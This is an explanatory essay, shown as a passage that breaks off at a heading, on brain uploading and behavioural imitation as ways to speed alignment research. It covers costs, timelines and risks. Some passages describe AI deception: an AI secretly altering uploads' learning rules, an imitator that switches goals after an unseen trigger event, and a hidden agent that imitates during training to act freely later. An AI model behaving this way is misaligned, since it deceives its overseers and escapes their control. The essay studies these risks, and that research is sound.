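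Davidad also estimated the cost of using X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. At the time, a synchrotron took about 600 seconds to image one cubic millimetre, and he expected further research to make this ten times faster. He calculated that imaging the expanded brain would then take about 3,000 years on one beamline, the station where the X-rays meet the sample. To finish in ten years, the project would need 300 beamlines at $10 million each, or $3 billion. Without the tenfold speedup, it would cost over $30 billion.

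The low price of Davidad's $3 billion plan depends on the untested assumption that the shape of neurons and the size of their synapses are enough to predict how many receptors of each kind they contain. Receptors are the proteins that respond to incoming chemical signals. An X-ray scan would show shape and size but not receptors, because the chemical labels that distinguish one protein from another in visible light hardly work with X-rays. To test the assumption, researchers would first have to measure receptors in samples from every part of the brain, so they would still need the slower method.

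These estimates are from 2023, and some of the methods have since improved. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a technique called LICONN, which expands tissue about 16 times and imaged about a million cubic microns of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. Measured by the tissue's volume before expansion, that is nearly six times as fast as davidad assumed. At that speed, about 100,000 microscopes could image a human brain in ten years. If each microscope cost $200,000, the total would be about $20 billion.

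X-ray imaging has advanced too. SYNAPSE, a group of about ten synchrotrons in Asia and the Pacific, has reached one cubic millimetre per minute, the speed davidad hoped for, and aims to become twelve times faster. If a single beamline could work at that higher speed on expanded tissue, his method would require about 30 beamlines and cost around $300 million. However, SYNAPSE does not plan to image synapses, and people have only proposed combining its approach with expansion.

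These figures exclude tracing the neurons and correcting the traces, which at $100 per neuron would cost far more than the microscopes. They also cover only one imaging pass through the brain. If technicians had to wash out the labels, add new ones and image everything again, ten passes would take roughly ten times as much microscope time.

### What might the scan miss?

Davidad believes a scan can ignore most of what is in a brain. People react quickly, so individual neurons must work even faster. In that time, a chemical can spread only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so any other fast signal must be electrical. Voltages exist only across membranes, so he concludes that thinking depends on what happens in membranes and synapses.

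But membranes differ from place to place. They contain many kinds of protein, which turn chemical signals into electrical ones. The proteins also strengthen or weaken these signals and affect how quickly they fade. Davidad expected at least dozens of kinds to matter. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain has only a few hundred types of cell, each identifiable by shape alone. Davidad thought this unlikely because people store much of what they learn in the number of receptors at particular synapses, which can differ between cells of the same type. He estimated a 70% chance that measuring membrane proteins would be a serious obstacle.

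One team has labelled more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain by staining it repeatedly, but nobody has labelled that many across a whole brain. Repeated staining is one of the two methods davidad suggested. The other is to attach several colours to each label, like a barcode, so that one pass can identify many proteins.

Davidad gave a 30% chance that glia, the cells that surround neurons and can affect how they signal, would be a serious obstacle. But he said that glia probably also compute with proteins in their membranes, and that a scan would include them anyway. Sandberg added that glia seem to work slowly, so simulating them might take a lot of computer memory but not much processing. He was more worried that few scientists study glia, because a scan of cells that nobody understands may be hard to turn into equations.

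A commenter challenged the argument from speed, noting that many of the abilities people care about take minutes or hours, which leaves time for slower processes. For example, a worm learns to prefer a new temperature partly by changing the chemistry inside a neuron, which takes several hours and requires the neuron to make new proteins. This change happens outside the membranes and synapses that davidad wants to scan, so the scan might miss it. The example doesn't show that human memory works the same way.

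Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain works in order to make AI safer, is pessimistic about uploading a brain without reverse-engineering it, and gave eight examples in a 2023 post to explain why. The general difficulty, he writes, is that without a theory of the brain, nobody knows which details are safe to leave out. For example, they wouldn't know whether two types of receptor can share one equation, or whether the exact position of a synapse matters. And if a copy behaves strangely, its makers won't know whether the problem lies in the scan, the equations or something they never measured.

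A model can also fit the data for the wrong reasons. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, and the simulated activity resembled recordings from real animals. But its builders had to guess most of the wiring, and several sets of guesses could have produced similar activity. Sandberg feared that researchers on an uploading project would likewise keep adjusting numbers until a bad model fitted the data.

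Davidad suggested practising on organoids, small clusters of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record every cell in an organoid, then slice it, scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording. Another suggestion was to take an artificial network whose workings are known, generate a fake scan that presents it as brain tissue, and check whether the software can recover the network. Either test would expose many mistakes. But neither system has memories or behaviour to reproduce, so researchers would still need to copy an animal. The commenter who raised the worm's temperature learning would finish uploading the worm first, and davidad included a worm upload among the first projects he would fund.

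These tests are a reasonable reply to the demand for a complete theory. If a copied mouse remembered a maze the original had learned, its makers would know they had kept enough detail for that kind of memory, even if they couldn't explain why the copy worked.

### What would an upload need in order to do research?

An upload could answer questions and recognise its friends but still be unable to learn. A scan records the strength of each synapse at one moment. To learn, the simulation also needs the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear. Davidad said that an upload made by any method he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He compared such an upload to H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery.

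Byrnes thought an upload that cannot learn would be of little use. People can do many clever things without changing their synapses, such as picturing an upside-down purple tree and answering questions about it, but he thought GPT-4 could already do such things about as well. GPT-4 could not spend weeks working out something new and then build on it. An upload of the physicist Edward Witten without this ability would know far more string theory than GPT-4, but it could not write groundbreaking papers as the real Witten does. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so such an upload would now have even less to offer.

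Another participant asked whether a copy of a student, uploaded while walking into the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, could still solve the problems. Byrnes thought it possible, because most of the learning happens in the months of practice beforehand. The example suggests that an upload might manage a few hours of hard thinking without lasting changes to its synapses. But alignment research takes longer than an exam and may need new ideas.

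One way around this is to divide the research into pieces small enough to do without remembering the rest. The uploads would start fresh each time, read some notes, do one piece and write down the result. Davidad was very unsure whether difficult thinking can be divided this way. Even if it can, and even if the uploads could learn normally, he did not think uploading would save the world, which is partly why he stopped working on it. A commenter guessed that ordinary researchers with a hundred extra years would settle on a convincing but wrong solution and kill everyone. Others wondered why the researchers wouldn't notice the mistake in a century of work.

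An upload that can learn could slowly become less like the original person, so its makers would have to keep testing it. It would also need surroundings that keep it sane. One commenter thought this would require simulating much of a body and some of the outside world.

The last requirement is a computer large enough to run the upload. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain needs 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory and about 10^19 operations per second. The largest AI chip they mention holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the upload would take between 3,500 and 10,000 of these chips. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so running one upload at human speed would take about 10,000 H100s, or more if sending signals between the chips slowed them down. A commenter on davidad's plan estimated that a single upload would need 1.2 million of the older A100 chips.

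Even by the lower estimate, running Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers at 10,000 times human speed would take about five billion H100s. Running them at ordinary speed would take about 500,000, about as many as a very large AI data centre has today, and would cost far more than employing fifty living researchers to do the same work.

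## Would uploads come in time, or bring dangerous AI sooner?

Running an upload would cost far more than employing the person it came from, but computers get cheaper. Time may be a more serious problem, because uploads have to arrive before somebody builds dangerous AI, or something else has to hold that AI back until they do. Some critics also think that research on emulation would bring dangerous AI closer, because AI developers could use discoveries about the brain long before anyone could copy a person.

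### When might the first human emulation arrive?

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The median respondent expected the emulation of one *C. elegans* worm around 2045, one mouse around 2065 and one human around 2125. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that anyone could, even in theory, make an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. Fewer than one in eight of the people contacted took part, and few neuroscientists work on emulation, so these dates are a rough guide to opinion in the field.

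People closer to the work tend to expect emulation sooner. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulated how computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience might develop together, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, which appeared alongside the 2025 brain emulation report he co-wrote, suggested the 2030s for a convincing mouse emulation and the late 2040s for a human one. He called this optimistic, and it assumes that researchers first emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He allowed another 20 to 50 years for the human date. His "convincing" human emulation might also be a generic brain that cannot learn, whereas the research plan needs emulations of particular people that can learn.

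In 2026 one analyst, who expected AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, concluded that forecasts for AGI hardly overlap with these dates. The more likely range for AGI, 2031 to 2036, falls over a decade before Schons's date for a human emulation. The analyst's conclusion is slightly too strong, since someone who expects AGI around 2050 could reasonably think emulation might come first. But that would require Schons's optimistic date to hold and the emulation to be good enough to do research.

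Much more funding could speed up emulation, although not immediately. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that no more than 5,000 people work on emulation or in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. A sudden billion dollars would first have to pay for training people and building laboratories, which takes years.

### Which steps could AI speed up?

Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains, partly by improving simulations of neural circuits. The clearest gain would be in tracing neurons through brain images. A capable AI could do nearly all of this tracing without human correction. It could also choose better experiments, but it could not make brain tissue absorb chemicals faster.

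The analyst estimated how long a human emulation would take if AGI already existed and a project could spend about $10 billion. The project would first need three to twelve months to learn the rules by which neurons change with experience. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and the project would need at least one batch to work out the rules and another to check them. Copying and testing a mouse would take two to four months, and scanning a human another two to four. Most of these steps have to happen in order, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The analyst thought six months was just possible if everything worked the first time, but that more than a year was more realistic.

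Learning how neurons change is the most uncertain step. To see how an experience changes a neuron over several hours, researchers have to stimulate the neuron, wait, preserve it and then examine it, which destroys it. Nobody knows how many of these measurements they would need, but a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion.

Simulating the molecules inside a neuron could replace some of the experiments, but it is currently very slow. One node of a computing cluster recently took about ten days to simulate ten seconds of a single signalling process in one of the tiny bumps where a neuron receives signals. An AI might find much faster methods, though researchers would still want to check the results on real cells.

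The analyst used the AI model Claude for many of these estimates and described them as rough. The order of the steps seems more reliable than the number of months. A superintelligence might also find a completely different way to scan a brain. The analyst doubted this because any method has to extract a vast amount of detail from deep inside the tissue.

The first uploads might not think very fast either. A simulation has to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all its chips have to finish one step before any of them can start the next. At five times human speed, each step could last 20 microseconds. Calculating what the neurons do would take about 11 microseconds, leaving about nine for the chips to communicate. At ten times human speed, each step could last only 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone would take.

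Arbital's example assumed that uploads would run at 10,000 times human speed. At five times human speed, fifty uploaded researchers would do 250 researcher-years of work in a year. Each would occupy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model instead. Better chips could improve these figures but would also improve the AI. Unless somebody had restricted the AIs, they would probably be doing most of the research by the time the uploads were ready.

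### Trusting the AI that makes the uploads

If only a very capable AI can deliver uploads soon, people have to trust that AI first. Arbital's example of a task AI follows this order, but supporters often present uploads as a way to avoid relying on an AI that nobody fully understands.

How much people would have to trust the AI depends on which jobs it does. They could check its tracing of neurons against images from a different kind of microscope. Its rules for how neurons learn would be much harder to check, because an error might show only in how the upload's thinking changed over months. Common drugs alter people's mood and memory through small chemical changes, so slightly wrong rules could have similar effects. An AI could also influence the uploads deliberately by hiding a change in these rules.

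A project that trusted its AI this far could also ask it to work on alignment directly. Supporters reply that the first AI only has to solve an engineering problem. That is fair if the AI only builds machines and people can test what the machines produce, but it is a weaker reply if the AI also decides which details of a person are safe to leave out.

Meanwhile, other people would have AGI too, and for a year or more something would have to stop them from using it to build anything more dangerous. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, which proposes simulating a human's growth from an embryo instead of scanning an adult, has the same condition. It says this could work only if governments paused superintelligence for a long time, or if a human-level AGI finished the job during a short pause, which it considers unlikely. Either way, an enforcement system would have to come before uploading.

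The analyst used a simple model to estimate how much early research would help during such a pause. Suppose the pause has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, and uploads take *T* months to build. The chance that the pause lasts long enough is e^(−hT). Finishing Δ months earlier helps only if the pause would have collapsed during those months, which has a probability of about hΔe^(−hT). This probability is greatest when h = 1/T, where it is about Δ/(eT). Early research helps less if the pause is very stable, because there is little need to hurry, or very fragile, because the pause will probably end too soon anyway.

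The analyst guessed that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would save about 0.3 months afterwards, since a capable AI would quickly overtake most of the earlier work. With T = 12, the benefit is at most 0.3/(12e), or about 0.9%, so early research looks hardly worth funding.

However, this result depends on the project having access to AGI during the pause. A treaty like MIRI's draft would stop companies from building AGI, so scientists would have to develop uploading without it, which would take decades. If it took 25 years and early research saved two years, the same formula would give a benefit of up to 2.9%. The draft might also restrict connectomics, which would add to the delay.

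### What happens if the research gets only halfway?

Neuromorphic AI is based on principles of how the brain works, but doesn't copy any particular person. One critic of emulation research argues that getting between 5% and 95% of the way to a faithful emulation would be harmful, because it would help people build neuromorphic AI without producing an uploaded person who could make AI safer.

An emulation has to get many things right, and the critic argues that researchers will succeed with some of them years before the rest. Some parts of the brain are easier to reach than others, some types of cell are rare, and some changes take milliseconds while others take days. The critic calls the early successes partial brain emulations. An accurate long-term model of one neuron would count, and so would the methods for making it, because a partial emulation doesn't have to look like a person or even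 think.

If a partial emulation captures something that makes people intelligent, AI developers will want to use it. They have more money and staff than emulation researchers, and they can test new ideas immediately in their existing systems. They also don't need to reproduce the rest of the human mind. If they understand how the brain forms concepts but not where compassion comes from, they can combine concept formation with their own methods and leave out compassion. The critic concludes that emulation research grows more dangerous as it progresses and brings almost no benefit until it is finished.

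The critic considers some ways to avoid this. A project could copy the brain without trying to understand it, but anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex and experiment on it. A project could keep everything secret, but it would need many people for many years, and some would leave. Or it could simulate only the brain's fast electrical activity and ignore how neurons learn. That would give AI developers less to borrow, but an upload that cannot learn would be of little use for alignment research.

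These objections are strong against a large project that gets close to success. They are weaker against the whole range from 5% to 95%, because the critic does not show that every partial discovery would help AI developers. Much of the work involves building better microscopes, preparing cleaner tissue samples and measuring one animal's connections, and some of this might not be useful to developers.

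Arbital's list of possible catastrophes includes a more sudden version. Scientists scan a human brain in enough detail to see the synaptic vesicles, the tiny packets of chemicals that neurons release. They learn from the scan how the cortex and cerebellum work, and somebody soon builds a neuromorphic AI that doesn't share human values. The same page lists using a task AI to upload humans as a possible pivotal act, but it doesn't explain how the project would keep its scans from leading to the catastrophe.

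### Why supporters became less sure

Many people interested in AI risk once had high hopes for emulation. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought it would be a safer way to reach AGI. She and Shulman later pointed out that emulation needs advances that would also speed up brain-like AI. Salamon listed better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and was unsure whether they would help emulation or brain-like AI more.

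Participants in a 2011 workshop opposed speeding up emulation. According to a passage quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, their best guess was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. Yet they gave humanity only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if AI built from the ground up came first. They could therefore prefer uploads to come first and still doubt that funding emulation would make that happen.

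One reader questioned whether neuromorphic AI would come before uploads. They argued that knowing how a neuron works doesn't tell anyone how to build a mind, just as knowing how a transistor works doesn't tell anyone how to write an AI program. Another replied that neurons, unlike transistors, are already suited to building a mind, and that the brain gives developers a working example of how to connect them. The announcement of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) mentions earlier concerns that the neuroscience behind emulation might make AI more capable without making it safer, and reports that no consensus had developed.

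### Eth's comparison of three routes

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compared emulation with neuromorphic AI and AI designed from the ground up. He agreed with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI would be the most dangerous of the three. It would be messier than a ground-up design, and so harder to give chosen values, and unlike an emulation it would not inherit a particular person's compassion. Safety first falls as AIs more closely resemble a human brain, then rises steeply for a faithful copy.

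Bostrom seemed to prefer ground-up AI to come first. He expected it to eventually become the most powerful kind, so starting with uploads would mean two dangerous changes instead of one. Eth thought the second change would be less dangerous if capable, ethical uploads managed it, because they could think quickly and give an AI far more feedback about human values than ordinary people could. But he admitted that if companies were competing to copy the most profitable workers, the uploads might not be especially ethical, and their employers might neglect safety.

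Even so, Eth supported faster work on emulation only if it did not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. He thought nanoscale neural probes might meet this condition. These devices would sit inside a living brain and record chemical as well as electrical signals from many neurons at once. Better probes should help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, because an emulation needs those details, while the builders of a neuromorphic AI can learn a few general principles and invent the rest.

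The probes would also help neuromorphic AI, since Eth expected them to advance neuroscience, one of its two main requirements. He answered that small changes matter most in a close race. If neuromorphic AI were going to arrive three years before emulation, probes that gave emulation a relative gain of five years would reverse that order. If ground-up AI were fifteen years ahead, the same gain would not be enough for neuromorphic AI to overtake it. Emulation would not come first either, so the probes would make little difference either way. The situation in 2026 looks more like this second case than the close race Eth had in mind.

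### Would a brain map teach developers much?

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) agreed that uploads would probably come too late, because anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it can build a brain-like AI first. He still supported mapping the brain. In his theory, the cortex, cerebellum and some other regions run general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that produce drives such as hunger and, he thinks, the social instincts behind compassion.

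A map of the cortex mostly shows what one animal has learned. In machine learning terms, it shows the trained model but reveals little about the training method. Scientists have also already studied the cortex extensively, so another map would add little. A map of the hypothalamus could help a lot, because its circuits are more varied and less well known. Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drives these circuits produce before anyone works out the learning algorithms, so that the builders of a brain-like AI would know how to make it care about people.

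Byrnes and Arbital therefore disagree about what somebody could learn from a detailed scan. The catastrophe Arbital describes could happen only if the scan revealed the brain's learning algorithms, and Byrnes doubts that it would reveal much about them. His argument applies better to maps of connections than to emulation as a whole, because an upload that can learn needs the rules by which its neurons change, and he would prefer that AI developers not have those rules.

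Byrnes also saw a small chance of using the maps for uploads. If a complete human connectome were ready before anyone understood the brain's algorithms, emulation and brain-like AI might become possible at nearly the same time. With good secrecy and some luck, a project might then have a few years with uploads but no brain-like AI. He acknowledged that a connectome lacks some information an emulation might need, and that collecting it could use up those years.

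Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* proposes a $150 million programme based on similar reasoning. Over five years, it would map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. The vole forms lasting pairs, the tree shrew is highly territorial, and the mole-rat lives in cooperative colonies. Researchers could compare the maps to look for the circuits that make some mammals more sociable than others, and use what they find to design better reward signals for AI.

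This would be one of the more direct tests of whether brain maps help with safety, but nobody has yet shown that a mole-rat's reward circuits would make a language model more cooperative. Marblestone and Payne also expect the programme to help engineers design energy-efficient neuromorphic chips, and its final year would include planning for brain-inspired spin-offs. The same maps could therefore help both safety research and the development of brain-inspired technology. Because the programme would publish all its data, it could not control which developers used them.

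### How much has AI needed neuroscience?

Most recent progress in AI has come without detailed brain data. The analyst estimated that neuroscience now speeds up AI research by about 3% on average, though they thought zero was the most likely figure. If $100 million is about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience funding, spending it on emulation would bring AGI forward by 0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days, or about 0.8 days.

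The critic's answer is that neuroscience may have contributed little because it has not yet uncovered the parts of the brain that matter most. A project close to copying a person would have uncovered them, so neuroscience's record is a poor guide to such a project's effects. The analyst allowed for something similar, giving a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that would advance AI by five years. That averages to one extra year of progress per decade, or 10%, which the analyst thought was generous.

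Both could be right about different amounts of research. Another $100 million for microscopes and worm experiments probably adds very little risk. The estimate is much less informative about the risk of a programme costing tens of billions that was about to work out how human neurons learn. Only a programme like that would be likely to produce uploads, so its supporters could not cite the low risk of small grants as evidence that it was safe.

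Experiments on small animals could settle some of this before anyone worked on a human brain. Suppose researchers copied a worm or a young fish well enough for the copy to learn as the original does. AI developers could then test whether its learning rules let ordinary networks learn from less data. If the rules helped, the critic's fear would be much more plausible, and researchers would have a reason to stop publishing such rules before moving on to mammals. If several attempts produced no improvement, the risk from the next stage would look smaller, although a mammal's cortex might still contain something useful that a worm lacks.

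Existing brain maps offer an easier test. Developers can already download the wiring of a whole fly brain and of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. If neither map leads to better AI methods over the next few years, that would support Byrnes's view that neural connections reveal little about learning. Supporting his hopes for safety would require separate evidence, such as an AI that behaves better in unfamiliar situations because its designers copied a circuit from the hypothalamus.

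The answer also depends on how fast ordinary AI progresses. If progress continues at its present speed, developers will have little need to learn from the brain, and uploads will probably arrive too late to help. If progress stalls, uploads will have more time to arrive first, but developers who have run out of other ideas will be much more interested in what emulation researchers have found.

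## Could a model trained to imitate a person replace a brain scan?

If brain scanning will probably come too late, a project could try to copy someone through behavioural imitation. Developers record what a person says and does, along with what the person saw and heard beforehand, and train a model to predict the person's next word or action. The record might include emails, research notes, keystrokes and meetings. To use the model, developers give it a new situation, carry out the action it predicts and feed the result back in. Over many such steps, the model works through a problem roughly as the person might have.

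Copies of the model could do research at high speed, like the uploads in Arbital's example. Or one copy could supervise another AI by predicting whether the person would approve of each step. Supervision is less demanding than research because each prediction is short and the real person can check a sample of them.

### A proposal from 2025

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 essay, presents alignment as a gradual form of uploading. It starts from the claim that an upload would care at least a little about the person it came from. Its author suspects that a smarter agent can truly serve someone only if it is built around a model of that person. As an AI kept learning what its user wanted, it would need an increasingly detailed model of the user, until the model amounted to an emulation.

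One reader objected that any powerful AI that deals with a person will learn to model them, whether or not it is on their side. The author replied that the difference is whether the AI uses the model to make its decisions. In the essay, the author also accepts that a completely selfless person, who serves other people without being a copy of them, may be a counterexample. The practical proposal doesn't depend on this argument, since imitation could be useful even if other kinds of alignment were possible.

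The builders would train a new model from scratch, giving it measurements of the person's brain and body as well as what the person perceives. At first the measurements would be recent, which makes the next action easy to predict. But a model could then succeed by detecting a decision the person had already made, so the builders would gradually switch to older measurements. For example, the data might end a tenth of a second before a keystroke early in training and a minute before it later on. Once the imitation worked, they could run it faster. In the proposal's scenario, governments or companies have paused more dangerous AI, and the imitation speeds up alignment research 100 times.

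The brain measurements are meant to answer a warning from Yudkowsky, who compared a model that predicts people to an alien actress playing a human. A simulation of a person only has to produce one plausible action, but a predictor has to estimate how likely each action was. If someone has a one in 1,000 chance of writing a particular sentence, estimating that chance by simulation would take thousands of runs. Training might therefore produce a model that is smarter than the person and predicts their behaviour through alien reasoning. The essay accepts this argument but notes that a single run is enough when the available information fully determines the next action, and brain data brings the problem closer to that case.

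The author also warns strongly against starting from a large existing AI model. A new model would probably not begin much smarter than the person it imitates, so it would be less dangerous if the other precautions failed.

According to a note added to the essay, the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the model doesn't have to predict the outside world. Suppose a mathematician's next email depends on a colleague's reply. If the builders leave the reply out of the data, the model has to predict the colleague as well, and then whatever the colleague was reacting to. Training would reward it for understanding the world in general, and could produce a superhuman forecaster instead of a copy of one mathematician. The builders would therefore need an environment where they could record everything that affected the person. A sealed room with a screen and keyboard would make this easier, but they would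 then learn mainly how the person behaves in that setting.

Training from scratch also requires a lot of data. A person who speaks and writes 15,000 words a day produces about 55 million words in ten years, while developers train leading language models on trillions. Brain measurements would add much more information about each moment, but probes inside the brain still reach very few neurons, and sensors outside the skull pick up only the blurred activity of very large groups of them.

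### What Michael Cohen's results guarantee

The essay credits the AI researcher Michael Cohen with arguing for the same general approach. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks the person for help when it is unsure. It starts with a large collection of possible models of the person, each with a weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the person act. It then ranks the models by weight and counts a model as a serious candidate if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

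The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives it. Suppose one candidate gives a researcher a 70% chance of accepting a proof and a 30% chance of rejecting it, while another gives 40% and 60%. The imitator accepts with probability 40%, rejects with probability 30%, and asks the researcher the remaining 30% of the time. It asks less often as the candidates' probabilities converge.

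Let *w* be the starting weight of the model that correctly describes the person. The chance that this model always remains a serious candidate is at least 1 − α/*w*. If *A* is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of the imitator's chances of asking, over its whole life, is at most *A*α⁻³(24/*w* + 12). Because that sum is finite, the chance of asking has to shrink towards zero. If an event would have been very unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. This limit covers disasters that have never happened and does not require a world that can be restarted after a mistake.

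The guarantee assumes that one of the starting models describes the person exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The last result also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. And the builders have to set α well below *w*, which they can only estimate.

In a simulated test, the imitator replaced a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three-eighths of the steps involved a client request, so it needed help with roughly 4% of its decisions.

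That is a good result, but the proven limit is far too weak to explain it. With the test's settings of 17 actions, α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal weights for 531,441 models, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The limit would be much higher for a real person. If the starting weights halve with each extra bit in a model's program, even a person a 1,000-bit program could describe would have *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the limit would exceed 2⁴⁰⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest starting with a period of pure observation, which would usually raise the correct model's weight. The theorem shows that cautious imitation is possible in principle, but it gives a project no practical way to tell when an imitator can run unsupervised.

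Asking the person for help also limits how fast the imitator can work. If the imitator thinks 1,000 times faster than the person and asks about 1% of its decisions, the person would have to make decisions ten times faster than normal. They would also have to catch up on the imitator's work before they could answer sensibly.

### Other ways to copy someone without a scan

Turchin also expected brain scanning to lag behind AI, and suggested several alternatives to a scan for his AI police. One is a functional model of the brain, built from blocks connected like the regions of a real brain. Each block would reproduce what a region does with its inputs, but could work quite differently inside. An artificial hippocampus, for example, could use any machine learning method that gave the right outputs. The model would copy the brain's general organisation but not its cells. Turchin worried that a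 simple and effective version would be exactly the general AI he wanted to prevent.

Turchin's second method, side-loading, starts with a general model of a human mind and adjusts it until it behaves like a particular person. It copies habits and opinions, but he did not know how to add a large set of personal memories without repeating the person's education. His third method is direct behavioural imitation, which he compared to teaching a car to drive by showing it hundreds of thousands of hours of human driving.

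Some people already attempt side-loading with language models. A commenter on the 2025 essay described giving a model a very long prompt about a person and reported surprisingly good results. The author doubted that such a copy would behave correctly in new situations, and thought prompting an existing model was even worse than training it further.

In 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed a different approach called "cognitive emulation". The company wanted to build AI systems that reason in human-like steps people could follow, and whose limits people could understand. Such a system would copy the general form of human reasoning but not any particular person's memories or values. Its builders could check its work more easily than that of a copy trained only to match a person's outputs, but they would still have to decide what goals to give it.

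Training a model on recordings of a person's neural activity is a middle option between imitating their behaviour and scanning their brain. The recordings can show that two identical answers came from different processes, which the answers alone could not. But they contain only the activity that occurs during recording, so a memory the person never uses in that time might not appear in them.

### When two models fit the same record

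Suppose developers train two models on ten years of a researcher's notes and reviews. She accepts an argument only when she can explain every step herself, but the arguments she accepts also tend to have a clear, cautious style. One model learns to check the steps and the other learns to recognise the style, yet both might predict her recorded decisions equally well. If a more capable AI then writes a clear, cautious argument with a hidden flaw, the first model may reject it, but the second will accept it. Research on superintelligence would involve many situations new to both the researcher and the models.

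*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a general form of this objection. For any model of a person and any event that has never happened, a second model can make identical predictions until the event occurs and then pursue some other goal as effectively as possible. Its program needs only Δ extra bits to specify the event, the goal and a search for good actions. A predictor that favours short programs therefore gives the second model at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Data from before the event can't change that ratio, because the two models have made the same predictions.

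With Δ = 20, the ratio would be about one in a million, and it would probably be smaller for a real program, which would need more bits. This chance would hardly matter if the imitator picked actions in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It matters more if developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results and can make a rare behaviour common. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from the original imitator, but for a switch of this kind, the penalty over the model's whole life is limited to roughly Δ bits, however much the imitator has learned about the person.

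Cohen and colleagues also trained an existing language model in this way and found that it exploited the fact that the imitator rarely rules out simple behaviour. The result was bad but not catastrophic. They recommend instead keeping the AI close to an imitator that asks for help, but they could not test this because the ideal version would take too much computing. Developers who want their imitator to surpass the original person as a researcher would therefore be tempted to use the kind of training that makes the imitation less reliable.

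Small errors can also build up. The 2021 paper describes Ross and Bagnell's earlier result that a simple imitator's total errors can grow with *T*²ε, where *T* is the number of decisions in a run and ε is the error rate per decision. This happens because one mistake may lead to situations the person never faced, where further mistakes are more likely. For 1,000 decisions and an error rate of one in 10,000, that is up to 100 errors. With better training, in an environment where mistakes are recoverable, the figure falls to *T*ε, or 0.1. Mistakes in research are often recoverable, but only if the imitator has copied the person's ability to notice them.

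An imitator, like an upload, would be of little use for long research projects unless it could also learn the way the person does. The 2025 essay treats this as an unsolved problem and calls for a theory of how models learn to keep learning.

### Could an imitation hide a different mind?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic about pure imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, which a highly advanced imitator should not do.

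Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for the opposite view. One is that a predictor could develop an internal agent that decides what to think about, and that this agent would seize power to make the predictor more accurate. They reply that the agent's choices have never had any visible effect outside the calculation, so the simplest theory it could form is that they affect only the calculation. It would therefore have no reason to act on the world.

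Another objection is that a model able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which will discover that power is useful. The reply is that a model does not carry out a plan just by working it out internally. The planner would also imitate ordinary human planning, which is often lazy, rather than search for the best possible plan.

The most worrying argument is that a hidden agent with its own goal might imitate the person during training so that it could act freely later. Cohen and Hutter doubt this because part of the network would still have to work out what the person would do, and the hidden agent would only be useful for passing that answer on. Since passing it on takes no intelligence, they expect training to replace the agent with something more useful. They admit that their reasoning is not conclusive.

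Their replies make a spontaneous takeover by an imitator look less likely, but don't show that it would copy good judgement. The researcher's imitator that judges arguments by style has no secret plan, but it would still approve the flawed one. The 2025 essay also expresses less confidence than Cohen and Hutter do, arguing that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default.

In the discussion of the essay, a critic pointed out that machine learning has long had trouble with situations unlike the training data. The author answered that methods are improving in practice and that the theory is catching up. Builders might also be able to ensure that an imitator that fails to copy someone's values in a new situation also fails to copy their abilities. That would make failures less dangerous, but an imitator that copied neither would be useless for research.

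Using machine learning to fill gaps in a scan can cause the same problem, but a scan, unlike a behavioural record, at least includes the connections that produced the behaviour.

### Tests on particular people

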